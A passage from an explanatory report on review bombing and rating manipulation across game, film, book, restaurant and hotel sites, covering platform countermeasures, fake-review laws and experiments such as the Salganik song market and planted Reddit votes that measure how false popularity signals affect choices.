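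The reviews probably did little to hide the game from other shoppers. According to *User Reviews*, a page in Valve's Steamworks guide for developers, a game's score affects its visibility in the shop only when fewer than 40% of its reviews are positive, and a "Mixed" game is above that limit. The reviews were more useful as a public count of angry customers. Steam lets people review only products they have launched, and only reviews from accounts that bought the game on Steam count towards the score.

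Other circumstances favoured the players. The developer, Arrowhead, seemed to be at odds with Sony over the requirement. Sony had also withdrawn the game from sale in over 177 countries, according to PC Gamer, so its policy was losing it potential buyers. And Sony could meet the players' demand simply by cancelling a plan. Inverse contrasts their clear complaint with the campaigns that reactionary agitators run against developers' political views, such as the one against *The Last of Us Part II*. A studio can hardly satisfy such a campaign without remaking the game.

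Valve tells developers that it has not seen a correlation between review bombs and purchases. Unlike outside researchers, it has the sales records to check this, but it publishes no figures with the statement, which appears in a passage meant to reassure developers. A review bomb could also put off some buyers while its publicity attracted others, and a simple correlation would miss both effects.

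### Films, and IMDb's secret weights

In 2023, many users of IMDb, a film database with ratings from 1 to 10, gave low ratings to Disney's remake of *The Little Mermaid*. Baker-Whitelaw, writing for the Daily Dot, links the campaign to the racist backlash against the casting of Halle Bailey. The unweighted average was 4.7, but IMDb displayed 7.0 with a notice about "unusual activity". If the film's real audience averaged 7.0 and everyone in the campaign gave it a 1, the campaign cast nearly two in five of the votes.

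IMDb shows every vote in a breakdown but calculates the headline score with a secret formula. An employee on the IMDb forum wrote that it applies "several countermeasures" against people who vote only to inflate or deflate a rating. Stephen Follows, a film researcher, guesses in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score* that the formula uses an account's age and voting history, as well as sudden bursts of votes. Secrecy makes the formula harder to defeat, but someone who honestly hated a film can't tell whether their vote counts in full.

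IMDb's weighting did not give a normal score to *Queen Cleopatra*, a four-part Netflix series that was review bombed for showing Cleopatra as Black. The series has a score of 1.2, and 93.7% of its 88,000 votes are ones. Even if every other vote were a 10, the plain average would be below 1.6, so IMDb could produce a normal score only by ignoring almost everyone who voted. Critics rated the series 45 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic. When its director, Tina Gharavi, complained, IMDb replied that the rating was correct and calculated by the same method as all the others.

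Gharavi told Follows that the campaign generated publicity and increased viewing, and that the series reached number four worldwide on Netflix and number one in several territories. A series can therefore draw a large audience despite a terrible score, but the rankings don't show that the campaign enlarged the audience, since nobody knows how the series would have done without the dispute.

Follows also examined 85 million votes on 73,000 films and found that over 10% of the films had an unusually high share of ones, tens or both. He compared each film with others from the same country with similar scores, and flagged shares at least two standard deviations above the norm. If the shares followed a bell curve, this method would flag around 2% of films at each end even without organised voting. A film can also get many tens because voters love it, as with *The Shawshank Redemption*, where tens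 make up 55% of the votes. The 10% is therefore better read as a measure of how many films divide or excite voters than as a count of campaigns.

IMDb's score is lower than the plain average for almost four in five films. Follows suspects that nearly every film has a few people, such as its cast and crew, who vote 10 to help it. IMDb's formula seems to correct for promoters more often than for demoters, although demoters get most of the publicity.

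Promoters and demoters sometimes fight over the same ranking. In early 2026, an episode of *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms* briefly matched the rating of the *Breaking Bad* episode "Ozymandias". Some fans gave the new episode tens, and others gave it ones to protect the older episode. Near the top of the scale, the fans giving ones have a large advantage, because a single 1 cancels 44 tens when an episode's unweighted average is 9.8.

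### Books, and a pause on all ratings

After Donald Trump chose J.D. Vance as his running mate in 2024, Goodreads blocked new ratings of Vance's memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*. Goodreads told users who clicked on a star that ratings were "temporarily unavailable", possibly because of unusual behaviour, in a notice reproduced in 404 Media's *Dunking on J.D. Vance’s ‘Hillbilly Elegy’ Is ‘Unusual Behavior,’ Goodreads Says*. The notice did not include the number of suspicious ratings, so outsiders could not judge how large the campaign was. Sales would be a poor measure of the campaign's effect, because the nomination that provoked it also advertised the book.

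Publishers Weekly reported that Goodreads announced the pause in October 2023, after a summer of criticism. The pause stops a campaign at once, but it also stops everyone else from rating the book, including someone who has just finished it and disliked it. It also does little for obscure authors, whose books are the easiest to drag down because they have few ratings. Jane Friedman, a publishing industry veteran, told KPBS (2023) that the pause would help popular writers such as Elizabeth Gilbert, but that low-level attacks are too small for Goodreads to notice.

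Review bombing can harm an author before a book is published, because Goodreads accepts ratings from people who have read advance copies. In December 2025, Goodreads (2025) announced that people who rate an unpublished book must confirm that they have read it and are asked where they got their copy. They can no longer rate a book while it is on their "Want to Read" shelf. These steps make casual attacks harder, but they rely on users answering truthfully.

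Goodreads' current *Rating and Review Guidelines* allow the site to remove ratings from people who haven't read the book or who rate it for reasons irrelevant to its contents. They also cover ratings that "artificially inflate or deflate" the average. Read literally, the guidelines would apply to ratings by the helpers in the model by Fedorova and colleagues, who rate niche books that don't interest them.

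### Restaurants caught in politics

A local restaurant with few ratings can suddenly become national news. In June 2018, the co-owner of the Red Hen in Virginia asked Sarah Sanders, then the White House press secretary, to leave. The restaurant's page on the review site Yelp went from under 100 reviews to 15,000, according to Axios' *The big picture* (2018). Some people also gave bad ratings to unrelated restaurants with the same name. Axios' *D.C. restaurants hit with "review bombs"* (2021) reported that, according to Yelp, such campaigns were increasingly common against restaurants that required proof of vaccination.

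Yelp removes reviews that do not describe the reviewer's own experience as a customer. Will Payne, a geographer at Rutgers University, examined how this works in a 2024 article in *Big Data & Society*, summarised in Rutgers' *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business*. He collected tens of thousands of reviews of American businesses that became involved in political controversies between 2004 and 2021, then studied two pizzerias in detail.

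| | Comet Ping Pong, Washington | Pi Pizzeria, St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The false "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory of 2016 | In 2017 the owner publicly supported Black Lives Matter |
| Where reviewers lived | Mostly on the West Coast | Mostly in the St. Louis area |
| What they wrote | Mostly negative | Evenly split |
| Reviews that Yelp removed | 283, of which 229 gave one star | 588, mostly supportive |

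Yelp's policy worked as one would hope at Comet Ping Pong, where it removed attacks from people who lived thousands of miles away. At Pi Pizzeria, it mostly removed praise from local people, some of whom had thanked the owner for standing with them at protests against police violence. Payne considers these reviews legitimate. Their average rating was close to the four stars of the remaining reviews, so removing them can hardly have changed Pi's score, but other customers could no longer read why neighbours supported the restaurant.

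Payne's comparison suggests that location could help separate local opinion from a distant campaign. But Yelp users report their own location, and attackers would probably lie about it if Yelp filtered by it. Neither Yelp's approach nor Google's suits both restaurants. Google rarely removes political reviews, so Comet Ping Pong still has dozens of Google reviews that mention Pizzagate.

### Tickets, delays and excluded weeks

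Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, once let people rate films before release, and opponents used this against *Captain Marvel* in 2019. The site ended pre-release ratings and then introduced verified ones, as CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Rolls Out New Policy For Audience Score To Fight Trolling* describes. Under its current rules, when the site can confirm that people bought a ticket, the default audience score includes only verified ratings. Clicking the popcorn icon shows a second score that includes everyone's ratings.

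To count as verified, a reviewer must have bought a ticket from Fandango, a related company, according to Fandango's owner, Versant. The technology writer M.G. Siegler objects that this leaves out everyone who buys elsewhere, so an honest critic who paid at the cinema has no say in the default score. The rule also burdens opponents more than fans, because fans were going to buy a ticket anyway, while opponents have to pay for the film they want to harm. Titles without verifiable tickets, including most television series, show the unverified score.

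The score is also the percentage of people who give at least 3.5 stars, so a one-star rating lowers it no more than a three-star rating does. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but it cannot stop a large group from voting against a film.

Metacritic lets users rate films, television and albums on the day of release, but they must wait 36 hours to rate games, according to its help page. The site introduced the delay in 2020, after opponents flooded *The Last of Us Part II* with low ratings. PC Gamer's *Metacritic implements a waiting period on user reviews for games* reports that a spokesperson said the aim was to give people time to play, but it describes the site as still quite vulnerable. The delay doesn't verify that reviewers have played the game, so a campaign can begin once the 36 hours are up. The delay also stops buyers from using the site to warn others on the first day that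 a game keeps crashing.

Steam leaves the reviews in place but excludes some from the score. In 2019, Valve announced a tool that monitors every game for unusual review activity and alerts a team of employees, who investigate the cause. If they decide a campaign is off-topic, they mark the period and exclude all reviews written in it from the score, according to a Valve statement quoted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. Users can set their own accounts to include these reviews in the score.

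GameSpot pointed out that when Valve excludes a review-bombing period from a game's score, honest reviews from those days also stop counting. For *The Binding of Isaac*, excluding 20 to 22 November would have removed 643 negative reviews and 677 positive ones from the main game's score. Valve argues that review bombs are short, so the score remains accurate without those days. This is reasonable for an old game with many reviews, but less so for a new game with most of its reviews from its first week.

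Valve's definition of off-topic matters more. In 2019 it included complaints about copy protection and licence terms, which many players regard as part of what they pay for. In its current guide, Valve describes business practices and the experience of a game's community as "valid feedback", and says it excludes a period only if the cause is unrelated to the product or service. The undisclosed music and the account requirement both count as valid feedback under this guide.

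### Telling a campaign from a bad product

Valve's tool can detect a surge but not its cause, since a broken update produces the same curve as a boycott. In *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024), Coronado-Blázquez tried to distinguish review bombs from ordinary bad ratings by their wording. He set criteria for which PC games on Metacritic had been review bombed, then trained a model on the English-language ratings. The model was right 88% of the time on data held back for validation.

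The model would probably work less well in practice than its accuracy suggests. It learned Coronado-Blázquez's own definition of a review bomb, so its accuracy measures how often it agrees with him. It would also wrongly flag many games if bombs are rare. Suppose one badly rated game in 20 has been bombed, and the model classifies 88% of bombed games and 88% of the others correctly. About seven in ten of the games it flagged would then be ones that players simply disliked. Employees could use such a model to decide which games to check, but a site that let it delete reviews would mostly silence honest critics.

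In *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021), Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo examined who rated the video game *The Last of Us Part II* and why. They found that ideologically motivated low ratings provoked a grassroots counter-campaign of high ratings, meant to repair the score. They conclude that theories of political disinformation can't fully explain the case, because the ratings also expressed values. A site that looks only for unusually low ratings would miss the counter-campaign.

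### Protest or manipulation?

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the difference between social protest and review bombing is partly a matter of perspective. When platforms call a campaign inauthentic, they claim to be protecting consumers, but they also protect companies from their critics. The article accepts that it is odious to attack a film because its female lead objected to a male-dominated press pool, but leaves open whether it is equally wrong to rate a business badly for its owner's politics. Only some buyers care how a company treats its workers.

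The argument is strongest when the critics are customers and the problem they complain about affects other customers. The *Helldivers 2* players had bought the game, and prospective buyers needed to know that it might soon require an account. The argument is weak for *Queen Cleopatra* because, according to Gharavi, tens of thousands of one-star votes appeared before most people could watch the series. People who are furious about a casting decision may be sincere, but their votes still give viewers no information about the series itself.

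Reviews about an owner's politics fall between these cases. A site could keep them visible but leave them out of the average, so that people who care can read them and the score still reflects the food. Protesters would then lose much of their leverage, because companies respond to the score.

Laws on fake reviews mostly leave review bombing to the platforms. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule bans six practices and allows penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). It targets businesses, such as those that buy or sell reviews. The EU and the UK ban fake reviews through consumer law, which governs how traders behave towards the public. An unpaid viewer who gives a film one star out of spite is not a trader, so these laws do not appear to apply, even if the viewer has not seen the film.

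*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a market for paid reviews, in which sellers recruit people, often through Facebook, to write five-star reviews in return for free products or commissions. The UK's competition authority has opened several investigations into large companies. Its Canadian counterpart is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up on its site, but has made no finding against the company.

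## Experiments that planted false ratings and popularity

A film's low score or a song's high play count matters mainly if it influences other people's choices. Researchers can rarely tell from real campaigns whether it does, because the dispute behind a wave of one-star votes also brings publicity, and a song may top a chart because it is good. Some researchers have therefore planted false ratings or popularity figures at random. Others have studied cases where a displayed rating changes but the underlying quality does not.

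Herding means choosing something mainly because it is popular. It can be sensible, since a crowded restaurant in an unfamiliar city is probably good. People have long exploited herding. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of claques, groups hired to applaud or heckle at the theatre.

### Forty-eight unknown songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero in each world, so the experiment had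 eight separate runs with the same songs.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less evenly than among visitors who saw no counts, and a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among the visitors who saw no counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with participants whose tastes and behaviour differed considerably from those of the first group.

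These counts were all true, but each world's early downloads depended partly on who happened to arrive first. A few dozen organised fans could have had the same influence.

Salganik and Watts planted false download counts in a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, published in 2008. They let true counts build up, then reversed the ranking for some later visitors, so that the most downloaded song got the count of the least downloaded, the second got that of the 47th, and so on. Other visitors continued to see the true counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Visitors who saw the reversed ranking also downloaded fewer songs in total.

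### Why only the best songs recovered

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the 2006 data and suggests an explanation. Other people's choices affected which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the 2008 results. Suppose that out of every 100 visitors, 30 listen to the song at the top of the list and 10 to the song at the bottom. Of those who hear the best song, 40% download it, and of those who hear the worst, 10% do. With true counts, the best song is at the top and gets 12 downloads, while the worst is at the bottom and gets one. With reversed counts, they switch places, and the best gets four downloads and the worst three. The best song still gains on the worst and will eventually overtake it, but the two songs together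 get seven downloads instead of 13.

Two middling songs might attract downloads from 25% and 20% of their listeners. If the weaker song had the top place and the stronger one the bottom place, the weaker would get 6 downloads and the stronger 2.5, so the false lead would grow. A song can escape a bad position only if its advantage in quality is larger than the other song's advantage in listeners, and few songs are that much better than their rivals.

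*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a related way to recover. If enough people resist the crowd and choose the better option, their choices give later visitors a reason to do the same. This requires some people to try items that look unpopular. If only two visitors in 100 had listened to the bottom song in the example, even the best song would have stayed behind the worst. So a planted lead should last longest where few people look past the top of the list and the competing items are about equally good.

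### One vote on a comment

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single planted vote on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one up-vote, one down-vote or no planted vote. The up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The down-vote did not significantly change the final score.

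According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of such experiments, comments that started with a down-vote got more down-votes than untouched comments, but also more up-votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his summary of the work, explains that some people follow a negative rating while others correct it, and the two responses cancel out. A planted vote of either kind also led more people to vote. Because users of the site generally preferred to vote up, the extra votes tended to correct a low score and inflate a high one.

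The researchers found no evidence that the planted votes had drawn in a particular type of user, such as people who always vote up, so they concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. The effect also depended on the topic and on whether the voter was a friend of the comment's author.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, repeated the test on Reddit. Their program voted at random on new posts and comments and recorded their scores four days later. They subtracted the planted vote before comparing the scores.

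| Experiment | Effect of one up-vote on the final score | Effect of one down-vote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments on a news site | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% |

Reddit users did not offset the planted down-votes, probably because Reddit orders posts and comments by score. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments only by time, according to Glenski and Weninger, so a down-voted comment stayed where people could see it and up-vote it out of pity. On Reddit, a down-voted comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct its score. Demoters therefore gain more on sites that order content by votes.

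The 37% figure is less reliable than it appears. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an up-vote, a down-vote or neither, so each group should have had about 32,000 comments. The actual groups had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952, a difference far too large to be chance. Some comments may be missing from the data, and if their loss was related to the votes, the comparison is biased. The three groups of posts are almost equal in size, as expected, so the smaller effects on posts are more reliable.

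### Place or number

In both the song market and Reddit experiments, popularity could affect people through the number they saw or through the item's place on the page. Salganik and colleagues ran one version with the songs in a random grid and another with them in a column sorted by downloads. Outcomes were more unequal and less predictable in the sorted version, but that version both changed the songs' places and made the numbers more noticeable.

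Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested the effect of a post's position separately from the effect of its displayed popularity. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's trending feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. They rotated the order of each set of ten posts across participants, so each post appeared in every position. Some screenshots showed the number of up-votes and comments, and others hid them.

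A post in places six to ten had about 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post at the top, although participants rarely gave its position as a reason. The vote and comment counts made no significant difference. Posts also did not seem more relevant, trustworthy or well made when they were placed higher. This fits the finding by Krumme and colleagues that people are more likely to listen to a song if it is popular, but not more likely to like it.

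All the posts came from a trending feed, so they already had many votes. Readers may learn much less from the difference between 20,000 and 40,000 votes than from the difference between zero and 200. The experiment can't show how early votes affect a post that nobody has noticed.

In a Danish survey experiment, Pedersen et al. (2024), *Political Predispositions not Popularity*, also found little effect from displayed numbers. The experiment varied the party behind a political Facebook post, its number of likes and the tone of its comments. People's willingness to like, share or comment on the post depended mostly on whether they already agreed with it. Political posts are a hard case for herding because most people know which side they are on, whereas listeners have no such loyalty to a band they have never heard of.

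### What half a star is worth

Comparing restaurants' star ratings with their sales doesn't show whether ratings affect sales, because good restaurants have both better ratings and more customers. Researchers can isolate the effect of the displayed rating by using Yelp's rounding. At the time of the studies, the site rounded each average to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with 3.74 showed 3.5 stars and one with 3.76 showed 4, though the two were almost equally good. If bookings jump at 3.75 and nothing else changes there, the displayed rating must be the cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

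Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, studied table reservations at 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. An extra half star on Yelp made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. Going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%, according to a university press release (Yang 2012, *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants*).

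The economist Michael Luca used the same rounding with revenue data from Washington State. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), he estimates that an extra star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%, so half a star would perhaps raise it by 2.5 to 4.5%. This is compatible with a 49% increase in sold-out evenings, because a restaurant that usually fills 38 of its 40 tables on a Friday needs only two more parties to sell out. Revenue also includes quiet lunches and Mondays, and spending by walk-in customers who may never look at Yelp.

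Using the same method, Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022) found in *Social learning and local consumption amenities* that poorly rated restaurants were more likely to close, especially in areas where many people use Yelp.

Because of the rounding, a campaign changes a restaurant's displayed rating only when it pushes the average past a threshold, much as with a place in a top-k list. The 328 restaurants had about 450 reviews each on average. For a restaurant with that many reviews and an average of 3.76, two one-star reviews are enough to lower the displayed rating by half a star, if Yelp counts them. If the average is 4.2, the same drop takes 74.

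A restaurant at 3.74, just below a threshold, has the strongest reason to write itself a five-star review, which weakens the method. If the more ambitious owners do this, the restaurants just above the threshold are no longer comparable with those just below. Anderson told Yang that manipulation seemed to be under control, since most restaurants had too many reviews for fake ones to outweigh. That is true of restaurants far from a threshold, but much less so of those near one.

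### Hotels and their neighbours

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for review manipulation among American hotels without trying to identify individual fake reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a fake review was therefore more expensive on Expedia than on TripAdvisor.

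Because the two sites may attract different travellers, Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether the gap between the sites' ratings was wider for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did. They expected the most cheating from independent hotels with small owners, because a large chain risks its reputation at every one of its hotels if caught.

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbour nearby. The estimates assume that TripAdvisor's users don't differ from Expedia's in how much they like independent hotels or the hotels next to them. If TripAdvisor attracted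 more fans of independent hotels, some of the seven reviews counted as fake would be real praise. The negative reviews next door are stronger evidence because a difference in users' tastes is less likely to explain them.

The result supports requiring proof of purchase, as Steam and Rotten Tomatoes now do, at least against people who fake reviews for profit.

### From restaurants and comments to music and video

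The effect of ratings seems to depend more on reputation than on the type of product. An extra half star on Yelp had no significant effect on restaurants already listed in well-known guides, but it raised the others' chance of selling out by 27 percentage points. In Luca's data, ratings affected independent restaurants but not chains. The 48 bands in the song market were also unknown. If the same holds for music, a planted signal should do more for a new artist than for BTS, whom most listeners have already decided to play or avoid. Fans of established artists, who are best able to plant signals in bulk, would then help their idols least by doing so.

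Luca also found that diners respond more strongly to a rating based on many reviews. A restaurant's average is easiest to change when it has few reviews, but the change then has less effect on diners. The same may be true of books and games with few ratings.

Extending these findings from a list to a personalised feed is a larger step. Visitors to the song market chose what to hear from a list that showed others' choices. On a video feed or in a playlist that continues by itself, the recommender selects what comes next. Users may never see a count, so they have little chance to copy others, and the planted signal works only if the software favours what is already popular. X's software does to some extent, since early likes help to decide which posts it tries out on strangers. The Reddit results are the closest match among these experiments, because votes there also changed what other people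 saw.

A feed could prolong or shorten a false lead. In the example with the two middling songs, the weaker one stayed ahead because the list counted downloads but not the people who listened without downloading. A recommender that records skips can compare the two songs and correct the mistake quickly. But the best songs recovered because listeners could scroll to the bottom of the list and find what everyone else had missed, which they can't do in a feed.

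Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence would be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the press add to it. Visitors to their experiment could take part only once and could not discuss the songs with one another. They chose from only 48 songs, few enough for a curious visitor to explore. On a service with millions of songs, most are effectively at the bottom of the list.

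The fall in total downloads when Salganik and Watts reversed a whole ranking should interest platforms most. The fan campaign in the Deezer test barely reduced the recommender's accuracy, but it promoted only one song. Neither experiment shows what happens when many fan groups promote their own songs at once.
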